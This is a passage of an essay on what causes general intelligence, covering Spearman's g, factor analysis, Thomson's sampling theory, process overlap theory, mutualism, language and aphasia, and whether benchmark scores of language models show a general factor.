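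But the reply is right that behaviour can be enough. If visitors from another planet learned several human languages, repaired their ship with local materials and negotiated a treaty, we would conclude that they were generally intelligent. We would know nothing about their brains or upbringing, but it would be hard to think of another explanation that covers everything they did. If that conclusion is reasonable for the visitors, it's reasonable for a machine whose behaviour is equally hard to explain in other ways.

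This suggests using tasks that are new to the system. Benson-Tilsen gives some examples of telling achievements, but reluctantly, because such a list encourages people to satisfy its wording without achieving what it is meant to test. An AI could come up by itself with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science unaided, or match existing language models with 300 times less training data. The last result could easily be misleading. A developer could train a small model on the internal activity of a large one and then report that the small model needed very little data, even though it had copied its abilities from a model trained on the usual large amount of text.

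It can be hard to say whether a task is new. Benson-Tilsen considered an experiment in which developers remove every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and see whether the model can invent the concept. The developers would presumably also have to remove the many later ideas in physics that depend on angular momentum. It is less clear whether they should remove the cross product, an operation on vectors that textbooks use to define angular momentum. Physicists had worked out a good deal about angular momentum before anyone developed the cross product explicitly, so leaving it in would give the model a large hint that the original discoverers did not have. But removing it might also remove other mathematics that the model needs. Benson-Tilsen concluded that the experiment was underspecified, and would not have been very surprised if a model had passed some version of it.

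Success on novel tasks is evidence against copying, but it is evidence against a narrow method only if the tasks also differ from one another. Most games of chess soon reach a position that nobody has played before, so Deep Blue regularly solved problems whose answers it could not have copied. A method built for chess still worked on all of them, because they were all chess positions.

*Well, That Happened Fast*, by Tree of Woe, quotes a *Nature* essay which reports that current language models solve unpublished mathematics problems and that training them on code improves their reasoning in other areas. Copying does not easily explain these solutions, and AI proofs of long-open conjectures are even harder to explain that way, but a powerful method specific to mathematics might produce both. The effect of training on code is harder to attribute to a specialized method, because a method that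 worked only on code would not improve reasoning about anything else. The models may have learned something more widely useful from code, such as how to break a problem into steps and keep track of them.

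## Whether the general factor in human test scores is a cause or a summary

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. The general factor, or g, summarises this pattern. If one mental capacity produced the pattern, that capacity would be a clear example of a cause of general intelligence. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether such a capacity exists.

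### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904. In the research behind *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman ranked boys at a preparatory school on four subjects, on musical talent, and on how well they could tell two similar pitches apart. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement (or −1 if one falls as the other rises). All the correlations were positive:

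| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

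Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics than with the ability to tell pitches apart, which would be odd if music depended on a separate musical faculty.

The columns are also roughly proportional to one another. The correlations of English, mathematics, pitch and music with classics are 1.16, 1.04, 1.02 and 1.11 times their correlations with French. A single common factor would explain this. Suppose classics correlates with the factor at a, French at b, and some third test at c. If the tests share only this factor, the third test correlates with classics at ac and with French at bc, so the ratio is a/b whatever the third test is.

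Spearman concluded that different kinds of intellectual activity correlate because they all depend, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". This wording leaves open whether there is one function or a group, and the later dispute is largely about that question.

The pitch results came from only 22 boys, but hundreds of later studies have found positive correlations among mental tests. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls this perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

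### How to extract a general factor

Factor analysis looks for a few latent variables that would reproduce the correlations among many tests. With a single factor, the model of a person's score on test i is:

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's score on test i, measured in standard deviations from the average, and g is the person's position on the general factor. The loading, λᵢ, is the correlation between the test and the factor, and eᵢ covers everything specific to that test, including luck on the day. If these specific parts are independent, tests i and j correlate at λᵢλⱼ, and the factor accounts for a share λᵢ² of the variance in test i. A computer program finds the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations.

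A single factor doesn't fully explain the correlations between tests, because similar tests share something extra. Spearman had already noticed that two Latin exercises correlated more strongly with each other than Latin did with French. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several separate abilities and no general factor, but those abilities turned out to correlate. Many later models, such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, therefore put g above the broad abilities. Kovacs and Conway point out that researchers can usually also describe the same data with correlated broad abilities and without g.

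In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in a varied set of tests, according to Krakauer. When all the correlations between tests are positive, factor analysis can always extract a general factor with a positive loading on every test, so the existence of the factor adds nothing to the finding that the correlations are positive. If every pair of tests correlated at just 0.05, there would still be a general factor, but it would account for only 5% of the variance. An explanation of the human general factor therefore has to show why the correlations among human abilities are so large.

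### One factor does not imply one capacity

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. Nearly everyone accepts psychometric g, but only psychological g would be a cause of general intelligence.

Kovacs and Conway contrast two claims about someone called John. The first is that if John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably also do better on a test of rotating shapes in his head. The second is that John used his general intelligence on both tests. The correlations between test scores support the first claim, but they don't show that John used the same ability on both tests.

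A factor also exists only where people differ. Kovacs and Conway write that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no g. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, agreed that it is not a mental process like learning or memory. He wrote that a process could be discovered by studying one person, but a factor only by studying several. He proposed that g reflects some property that affects all mental processes, such as their speed.

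Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a latent variable may cause the differences between people without describing anything that happens inside one person. To draw conclusions about what happens inside a person, researchers need a model of that person's mental processes.

### Mental speed and brain networks

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Jensen proposed mental speed, which is easier to test because researchers can time how quickly people respond to a light or choose between two buttons. In an early estimate using another researcher's data on about 1,100 children, Spearman found that faster reactions correlated with teachers' ratings of ability at only 0.19.

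Later results are similar. Kovacs and Conway describe a "0.30 barrier": almost any simple mental task correlates with IQ, but by less than 0.30, so each accounts for less than 9% of the variance. The condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, accounts for about 10% of the variance in g. Attention may explain much of the link between speed and IQ, since a person whose mind wanders will sometimes respond late. Speed probably contributes to g, but on these figures it does not explain most of the variance.

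Another candidate is a network connecting the frontal and parietal lobes of the brain. In a large review of imaging studies, no area was active in every study, but the areas active in most of them were typically in these lobes. Activity could accompany good reasoning without causing it, so brain damage provides more direct evidence. In one study that Kovacs and Conway cite, damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid IQ 6.5 times as large as the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain did.

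This is good evidence that the network is a cause of fluid ability. But frontal damage often leaves vocabulary and general knowledge intact, so the network does not look like a single capacity that people use for every test. Researchers have had less success finding g itself in the brain. The brain regions that correlate with g depend partly on which tests are used to calculate it. *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) reports that links between g and features of the brain often fail to replicate.

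### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's pattern didn't require a general factor. Suppose you throw equal numbers of red and white dice and add them all up, then rethrow only the white dice and add them all up again. If you repeat the whole procedure many times, the first and second totals correlate at 0.5, because they have half their dice in common. More generally, two totals of n₁ and n₂ dice that share s dice correlate at s/√(n₁n₂).

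In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson designed ten imaginary tests using 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but none towards more than five. For example, two tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

Thomson and some students threw the full set of dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. They then applied Spearman's check for a general factor, which should give about 1 if there is one. The result was 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version of the check, even though Thomson had built the tests without a general factor.

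Spearman objected to Thomson's deliberate choice of this arrangement of dice, and Thomson replied that many others would also have passed. The paper warns readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since it showed only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones.

### Two explanations with the same correlations

Thomson later developed the dice experiment into the sampling theory. According to this theory, the mind contains a very large number of small elements, which Thomson called bonds. These might be inherited traits, pieces of knowledge or habits of thought. Each test draws on a more or less random set of bonds, and two tests correlate because their sets overlap.

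A simple example shows how closely this can imitate a common cause. Suppose first that there is a single capacity, g, and that each of ten tests has a loading of about 0.71 on it (the square root of 0.5). Any two tests then correlate at:

0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5

Now suppose that there is no such capacity. There are 1,000 independent elements, all equally important, and each test adds up a random 500 of them. Any two tests share about 250 elements, so they correlate at:

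250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

Ten tests make 45 pairs, and in both cases all 45 correlations are about 0.5. Factor analysis would give the same answer for both, with loadings of 0.71 and a general factor that accounts for half the variance. But in the second case, only about one of the 1,000 elements contributes to all ten tests.

The two explanations also give the same correlations when tests draw on different shares of the elements. If one test draws on 64% of the elements and another on 25%, they correlate at √(0.64 × 0.25), or 0.4. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on a single factor also correlate at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. A test's loading is the square root of the share of elements it draws on.

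Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that this makes the sampling theory much less of a rival than it seems. Tredoux reasons that an element that can help with any test is already a small part of general ability, so Thomson has only divided g into parts. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. In the example, the total of a person's 1,000 elements correlates with each test at 500/√(500 × 1,000), or 0.71, just as g does. If all the elements improved a little, every test score would rise, as it would if g had risen.

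But the two explanations differ about what would happen if someone changed a small part of the mind. If g is the total of a thousand elements, improving one element would help a tiny amount on about half the tests and do nothing for the rest, whereas improving a single common capacity would help with all of them. A researcher could also, in principle, locate a single capacity, but if g is a total, there are only the elements to find or build.

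Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, similarly conclude that modern versions of the two models are statistically indistinguishable but give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

But a set of scores contains more information than its correlations. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, suggests treating each person as a point in a space with one dimension for each test. If there were one common factor, the points should lie along a single line, apart from random error, whereas with thousands of elements they could lie anywhere. This comparison would be hard to use in practice, because people may have lasting strengths on particular tests, which would move them off the line even if there were a common capacity.

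### Process overlap theory

The sampling theory does not easily explain the effects of brain damage. An injury can impair someone's spatial ability and leave their verbal ability intact, or the reverse. If each test used elements scattered at random through the brain, damage anywhere should make a person slightly worse at everything. The theory also implies that tests with high loadings on the general factor draw on many elements, but some of these tests seem quite narrow.

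Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory keeps the idea of overlap but makes the overlap less random. Each test uses processes specific to its subject matter, such as verbal or spatial ones. It also uses executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, update what is held in memory and suppress distracting responses. Even very different tests need executive processes, so tests share these more than they share the specific ones.

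One of their examples is a number series: 2, 4, 8, followed by a choice of 9, 12, 14 or 20. Most people immediately think of 16, which isn't available. To answer correctly, they have to suppress that answer and look for another rule. The differences could be 2, 4 and 6, which gives 14. The arithmetic is easy, and many people who get the question wrong will do so because they can't let go of the first rule. Puzzles made of shapes can require the same kind of suppression, which would explain why people's scores on the two kinds of test correlate strongly.

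A person can know what to do and still fail to do it. In experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues, people watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read aloud the letters from one of them. A sign near the end told them whether to switch to the other stream. Some people ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instructions correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of fluid ability did this, but very few people who scored above average did. People ignored the sign more often when the instructions were more complicated, even when the task itself was no harder.

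In Thomson's dice experiments, the dice add up, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Kovacs and Conway instead multiply the chances of success across different kinds of process. Leaving out the details of how they calculate each chance, the model for a spatial puzzle is:

P(correct answer) = P(executive success) × P(spatial success)

If a person has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a test item and a 30% chance of handling the executive part, the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. Perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 30%, so executive processes act as a bottleneck. In a group of people with weak executive processes, that weakness causes most mistakes on every test, so scores on different tests should correlate more strongly than they do among people with strong executive processes. Kovacs and Conway use this to explain the finding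 that the general factor accounts for more of the variance in groups with lower ability.

Research on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also supports the theory. Repeating a list of digits mostly requires storage. Remembering a list while solving other problems also requires executive processes, and performance on this second task predicts fluid reasoning much better. Two reviews found correlations of 0.72 and 0.85 between working-memory capacity and fluid ability, and a third found a correlation of 0.48 between working-memory capacity and g. Working memory therefore accounts for at least half the variance in fluid ability but only about a quarter of the variance in g.

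Some defenders of g claim Kovacs and Conway's theory as support, as in *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). Kovacs and Conway reply that their "executive processes" are not just g renamed, because there are several of them, they vary independently, and no single one has to contribute to every test. In their simulations, data generated without any single general ability still fitted a model with a general factor at the top.

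I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks for anyone interested in the causes of general intelligence, because someone who denies that a single capacity corresponds to g can still accept that some causes are broad. An executive process that helps with many kinds of task is a faculty in the sense used here, and improving it might make a person more capable in many areas.

### Reflective and formative models

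Psychologists describe the underlying disagreement using two kinds of measurement model. In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the measurements. For example, three thermometers in a room agree because the room's temperature affects all of them. In a formative model, the measurements make up the variable. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation, so a pay rise increases someone's status without giving them more schooling.

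A model in which g causes test scores is called reflective, and one in which g summarizes them is called formative. In process overlap theory, g is formative, but broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability are still reflective. Kovacs and Conway (2019) likewise treat IQ as an index of several specific abilities, not a measurement of one general ability. The 100-point AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is also an index of this kind.

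What it means for a test to work depends on which model is right. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and moves the mercury. A strong correlation is not enough. If taller children in a school read better because they are older, a tape measure will predict their reading scores without measuring reading ability.

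By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, an IQ test is a valid test of general intelligence only if general intelligence exists and affects the scores. If g is formative, the test is not valid for that purpose, even if it predicts success at school well. It might still be a valid test of fluid reasoning, and the total score might still be useful, as socioeconomic status is. This standard is stricter than most validity theory, which Borsboom and colleagues say concentrates on correlation and meaning, but it is the relevant one here because the question is what produces the scores.

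### The best evidence for a causal g

People who think g is a cause can point to how consistently it appears. Krakauer cites research in which sets of tests that different people had designed to measure apparently different abilities produced general factors that correlated with one another at more than 0.95. This would be very unlikely if g depended on a particular choice of questions. Researchers have also found evidence of a general factor in mice, so schooling and a shared culture can't be the whole explanation.

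General factors also predict educational attainment, job performance and health. Tests that load heavily on g can look completely different, such as vocabulary tests and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. Tredoux, who gives these examples, thinks any explanation of g must account for why such different tests load heavily on it. Tredoux thinks Thomson only assumed this, by letting every element contribute to every test.

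These findings make it hard to dismiss g as an accident of test design, but most of them are as consistent with many capacities as with one. The general factors from different sets of tests agree, for instance, but two sets of random tests in the example with 1,000 elements would also give the same general factor. Any test in one set would correlate at 0.5 with any test in the other, and dividing by the product of their loadings gives a correlation between the two factors of 0.5/(0.71 × 0.71), or 1. g's ability to predict outcomes doesn't settle the matter either, since a summary index such as socioeconomic status can also predict health.

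Evidence other than the correlations between tests is more useful. Kovacs and Conway cite brain damage and the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Scores on tests such as Raven's Matrices rose by as much as 15 points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If a rise in one general capacity had caused the gains, vocabulary scores should have risen a lot too.

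Defenders of g can answer that the gains, like the effects of local brain damage, involve specific abilities below g in the hierarchy. Kovacs and Conway accept that this might explain some of the differences, but they find it less convincing for brain damage. This answer also makes a causal g harder to test. If defenders attribute every uneven change to specific abilities, they need to say what would count as a change in g itself.

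Test scores could also correlate without a common capacity or overlapping tests. In the mutualism model, for example, abilities that start out unrelated come to correlate because they help one another develop. All these explanations predict positive correlations, so finding more such correlations can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to change one ability, for example by training working memory, and see which others changed.

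### What everyone has in common

Even a complete explanation of g would leave out some causes of general intelligence. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle in which people have to notice that shapes come in three colours. Someone who worked out the rest of the puzzle but saw no colours would have to guess between three answers. Yet among people with normal sight, small differences in colour vision have almost no effect on scores, so factor analysis would not reveal that colour vision matters. This would become obvious only if researchers gave the puzzle to colour-blind people.

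The same could be true of a faculty such as long-term memory. Almost everyone can store new information, so correlations among ordinary people's test scores mainly show the effects of having a somewhat better or worse memory, not the effects of having none. A faculty could be essential to general intelligence and still contribute very little to g, because nearly everyone has enough of it.

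## Capabilities that are both a cause and a result

Reading seems to be both a result and a cause of general intelligence. Children need memory and reasoning to learn to read, and once they can read, they can learn history, chemistry and cooking from books. Arithmetic and note-taking are similar. If abilities that intelligence produces often strengthen it in turn, there may be no way to sort capabilities into separate lists of causes and results.

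### Investing ability in knowledge

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction between fluid and crystallised ability. According to his investment theory, people develop crystallised ability by using fluid ability to acquire knowledge and methods. Two people with the same fluid ability may know very different things because one studied law and the other trained as a carpenter. Given the same lessons, people with more fluid ability should learn more.

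The two abilities change with age roughly as the theory suggests. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) cites research in which fluid ability peaked in early adulthood while crystallised ability tended to keep improving. People can keep adding to their knowledge after they stop getting better at solving new problems.

Knowledge helps people reason, so it can be a cause of fluid ability as well as a result. The theory in its simplest form keeps causes and results separate, because influence runs only from fluid ability to knowledge. A good short-term memory makes it easier to develop strategies, for example, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. Someone who has to remember the digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0, 1 will find it much easier after noticing that they form the years 1945 and 2001. Words can help too. *Language is primarily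 a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes experiments in which children did better on some problems about relative size when an adult called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby".

A defender of the one-way theory could reply that these are improvements in crystallised ability, since a learned method can't count towards fluid ability. That reply is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't keep causes separate from results. Learning algebra lets someone solve many unfamiliar problems, and general intelligence includes doing well on unfamiliar tasks, whatever resources a person uses.

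### The mutualism model

Van der Maas and colleagues developed a mathematical model, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. They introduce it by comparing the mind to a lake. If biologists found that lakes with clearer water also tend to have more kinds of plants and fish, they would probably look at how the parts of a lake affect one another before proposing a general factor of lake quality. Clear water lets plants grow, for instance, and plants help keep water clear.

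The model adapts an equation that biologists use for populations of interacting species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it changes. The growth rate is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at Kᵢ. The second term adds growth that depends on the levels of the other abilities.

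An ability stops changing when the two terms add up to zero. Its level is then:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose there are only two abilities, say reasoning (x₁) and vocabulary (x₂), and each helps the other equally. Then:

x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂
x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁

Substituting each equation into the other gives x₁ = (K₁ + M·K₂)/(1 − M²) and x₂ = (K₂ + M·K₁)/(1 − M²). If K₁ = 10, K₂ = 5 and M = 0.3, reasoning settles at 11.5/0.91, or about 12.6, and vocabulary at 8/0.91, or about 8.8, compared with the 10 and 5 they would reach alone.

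Now suppose a child grows up in a home with more conversation, which raises K₂ from 5 to 7. Vocabulary settles at about 11.0 instead of 8.8, and reasoning at 13.3 instead of 12.6, although K₁ hasn't changed. Raising K₁ would likewise improve vocabulary, so each ability is both a cause and a result of the other.

The one-way investment theory is a special case of this model, in which reasoning helps vocabulary but vocabulary doesn't help reasoning. With the original numbers, reasoning would settle at 10 and vocabulary at 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8. Raising K₂ to 7 would increase vocabulary to 10 without changing reasoning. The two theories therefore predict different effects on reasoning when a person's knowledge improves, which is one reason to study how schooling affects test scores.

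### Correlated abilities without a common cause

The same model can explain why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Suppose that K₁ and K₂ vary independently from person to person and by the same amount. Someone with an unusually high K₂ will have a better vocabulary and, through it, somewhat better reasoning. An unusually high K₁ likewise improves reasoning and, through it, vocabulary. Across many people, the two abilities correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.55 when M = 0.3, even though nothing in the model affects both abilities directly.

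Much weaker interactions are enough when there are more abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and compared three sets of assumptions:

| Limits (K) | Help between abilities (M) | Correlations between abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | About 0 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | None | About 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.05 for every pair | About 0.5 |

The second set represents a common cause and the third represents mutualism. A model with a single general factor fitted both sets well, and every ability had a high loading on that factor. An analyst with only the test scores could not tell which assumptions had produced them.

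Even an M of 0.05 can have a large total effect, because each ability gets help from 15 others, which have themselves had help. By the equation above, raising the limit on one ability by 1 would raise that ability by about 1.14 and each of the others by about 0.19. Those 15 small gains add up to 2.9, more than twice the gain in the ability itself. This helps answer the obvious objection to mutualism, that practising one skill usually does little for others. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) accept that such transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities, but point out that the model needs only weak help between some of the pairs. Some abilities can even hinder others, as when learning chess leaves less time for everything else.

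In the mutualism model, people can have the same high level of general ability for different reasons. One person may have high limits on several kinds of memory, another may have high limits on several abilities related to language, and a third may have no low limits. No single property shared by all three explains their high general ability.

If abilities start out unrelated and gradually improve one another, as the mutualism model proposes, the general factor should become stronger during childhood. Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor became only slightly stronger up to about age 10, and much or all of this increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm the model, though the study had important limitations.

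Van der Maas and colleagues reject the premise of Gignac's criticisms. They could also explain strong early correlations by assuming that the growth rates of different abilities vary together, perhaps because a child's home affects several at once. This would fit the data better but bring back a common cause for the early years. They accept that a common cause, overlapping tests and mutual help may all contribute to the correlations. Mutualism is therefore best taken as showing only that a general factor can arise without a common cause.

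### Language and thought in people

Language is a good test case because it seems very likely to be both a cause and a result of general intelligence. People need general intelligence to learn most of what they say, and they get most of their knowledge through language. If thinking itself depended on language, language would be one of the most important causes of general intelligence.

The best evidence against this comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people who can barely produce or understand sentences but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. Michalowski's MIT News article *Separating logic and language* (2026) adds that people with aphasia can still play chess and manage the family's finances.

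Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested logical reasoning in two people with severe aphasia. Both scored no better than chance on tests of understanding spoken and written sentences. The researchers showed them pairs of number lists, such as [5, 7] and [7, 5, 7], and asked them to work out the rule that turned the first into the second. Both patients did as well as people without brain damage, and explained the rules with gestures or sketches. They also scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of completing patterns of shapes. In brain scans of healthy volunteers, the areas that process language responded little or not at all to logical reasoning.

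Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion by comparing groups. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) studied 60 people who had had a stroke in the left side of the brain, 37 of whom had aphasia. When asked to put pictures in order to tell a story, those with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. They also did worse at spotting what was missing from a picture, which requires less reasoning, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as age and injury size. *Characteristics of Non-linguistic Cognitive Impairment in Post-stroke Aphasia Patients* reports a similar link between poor comprehension and poor reasoning.

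A stroke that impairs language often damages neighbouring brain areas too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing language. In Baldo and colleagues' study, the average injury was more than four times as large in people with aphasia as in the others. The researchers adjusted for the injury's size, but this doesn't fully account for which other areas it reached. The average scores suggest that people with aphasia had a particular problem with reasoning, but only five of the 37 were severely impaired at arranging pictures, the task that needed more reasoning, while seven were severely impaired at the task that needed less.

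The individual cases are therefore more informative than the group averages. If even a few people lose nearly all their language and still reason normally, an adult doesn't need language to reason. Language may still help, however. According to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, for example, language areas respond when people work out what is happening in a picture, even though people can do this without those areas.

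Good language skills don't guarantee good reasoning either. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who have varying degrees of intellectual disability but can process words and grammar well. Some people with brain damage also have great difficulty solving problems even though their language seems unaffected.

But the adults with aphasia had used language for decades before they lost it. Someone may have learned arithmetic from a teacher's explanations and still be able to do it after losing the ability to follow an explanation. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't address how language affects children who are learning to reason.

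Evidence from people who grew up without language is mixed. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no access to language until she got hearing aids at 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but badly on reasoning tests such as Raven's Matrices. Fedorenko and colleagues cite other deaf people who had little or no language for years but could still learn mathematics and reason about relationships, although some kinds of reasoning developed late.

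A child without language also misses most of what other people could teach them, so Chelsea's difficulties might come from a lack of instruction rather than a lack of words to think with. In either case, language would have been a cause of her later abilities. Language seems able to matter a great deal while a mind is developing and much less afterward.

### Predicting the next word

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks language has a different role in AI than in people. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article from September 2026. He accepts that people can lose language and keep other abilities, but argues that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in a language model.

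In *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025), Agüera y Arcas argues that some next-word predictions are trivial, such as the word after "Humpty", but others require knowledge or reasoning. In one of his examples, a shipping container can hold either 436 twelve-packs or 240 packs of 24, and the model has to predict which is better. It needs to work out that the options hold 5,232 and 5,760 items respectively, and to know that people usually want to fit more into a container. In another example, a woman called Jen hasn't gone outside for days since her dog died, and the model has to predict what her friends decide to do, which requires some idea of what they think she is feeling.

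Almost any test can be written as a next-word prediction problem, including a law exam, a programming problem or an intelligence test. Agüera y Arcas concludes that predicting words includes every task a person can do at a keyboard. Researchers used to call the problem "AI complete", meaning that a machine could do it properly only if it had general intelligence, so they expected next-word predictors to always be mediocre. But in 2021 a large predictor called LaMDA could hold an interesting conversation and do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do.

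Training a model on the apparently narrow task of predicting text could produce a wide range of abilities. Once the model has learned the stock phrases, it can reduce its errors further only by getting better at predicting the harder words, which come from every subject that people write about. A chess program, by contrast, can keep improving without learning anything about law, because law never helps it choose a move.

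The argument is less convincing as evidence that a particular model has general intelligence. Suppose that 95% of the words in a text are easy to predict and the other 5% need real reasoning. A model that always got the easy words right and guessed each hard one at random from five options would be right 96% of the time. So even if perfect prediction requires general intelligence, very good prediction might not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad abilities from excellent performance on one type of task. Predicting words includes many types of task, but an average score doesn't show which of them a model can do.

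Fluency can also make a model look more capable than it is, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They give more weight to a model's ability to do new tasks from a description, such as listing "equiantonyms" after being told that these are pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Success at this is better evidence of generality than passing an exam, because developers are unlikely to have trained the model on that task. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), accused them of moving the goalposts. Part of this dispute is about how well a system has to do a wide range of tasks to count as AGI, which an argument about prediction can't settle.

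Learning to predict text may not produce some abilities at all. Predicting each word from the text before it doesn't require a model to remember today's conversation next week. This fits GPT-5, which writes fluently but has no long-term memory storage. GPT-4 also wrote fluently, but scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning. Later models reason much better, but their developers also used other kinds of training, so prediction alone may not explain the improvement.

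Agüera y Arcas's partial answer is that where a model is weak, it can use language to call on other software. For example, a model that can't store memories can write notes to a file if its harness provides one. Language would then be a cause of general ability in the system as a whole, because it lets the model use many different tools. But the notes would be of little use to a model that couldn't decide what was worth writing down.

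The evidence from aphasia doesn't contradict this argument. Fedorenko and colleagues study the ability to process words and grammar, while Agüera y Arcas discusses predicting everything that people write, including their arithmetic and their guesses about one another's feelings. A person with good language but poor reasoning could probably complete "once upon a" but fail on the shipping container example. People, too, would need much more than language to do the whole task well. A language model gains general ability from training on that whole task, and its grasp of grammar is only one of the results.

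### Causes and results as roles

"Cause" and "result" may be roles that a capability has at a particular stage of development, rather than fixed kinds of capability. Reading is a result for a child who is learning to read and a cause for an older child who uses it to learn history. An adult who has lost language may still be able to do arithmetic that they could hardly have learned without it.

A capability that is both a cause and a result can still be much more one than the other. In the mutualism model, each ability has separate numbers for how much it helps each of the others and how much each helps it. Learning probably helps nearly everything, whereas passing a bar exam depends on many abilities and improves few of them. A capability is close to a pure cause if it helps the others a lot and gets little help from them, and close to a pure result if the reverse is true. Most capabilities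 probably fall somewhere in between, and where they fall may differ between a child, an adult and a language model.

Two abilities can each cause the other without circularity, because each effect takes time. A child's reading at seven affects their vocabulary at eight, which affects their reading at nine. Researchers can in principle measure each effect separately by improving one ability and testing the other later. Testing both on a single day shows only how good the child is at each by then.

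## The general factor in language-model benchmark scores

A language model that does well on a mathematics benchmark usually does well on benchmarks of law, history and programming too. People's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, but less strongly. The better models may have more of some general capacity, or it may only be that developers trained them with more computing power and more text, which improved many separate skills at once.

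### What changes when models take the tests

Adults who take an intelligence test learned what they know separately, and most have not prepared for the test. Krakauer lists several ways in which language models differ from them. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of internet text, and nearly all the models use the same network design, the transformer. Companies intend each new model to be better than the last. They also know which benchmarks people will use to compare models, and they optimise for those benchmarks.

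Benchmark scores can show a general factor just because the models were released at different times. If a psychologist gave tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing to children aged 5 to 15, the older children would do better on all three. The scores would therefore correlate strongly even if they were unrelated among children of the same age. A sample of models from several years has the same problem, because later models do better than earlier ones on nearly every benchmark.

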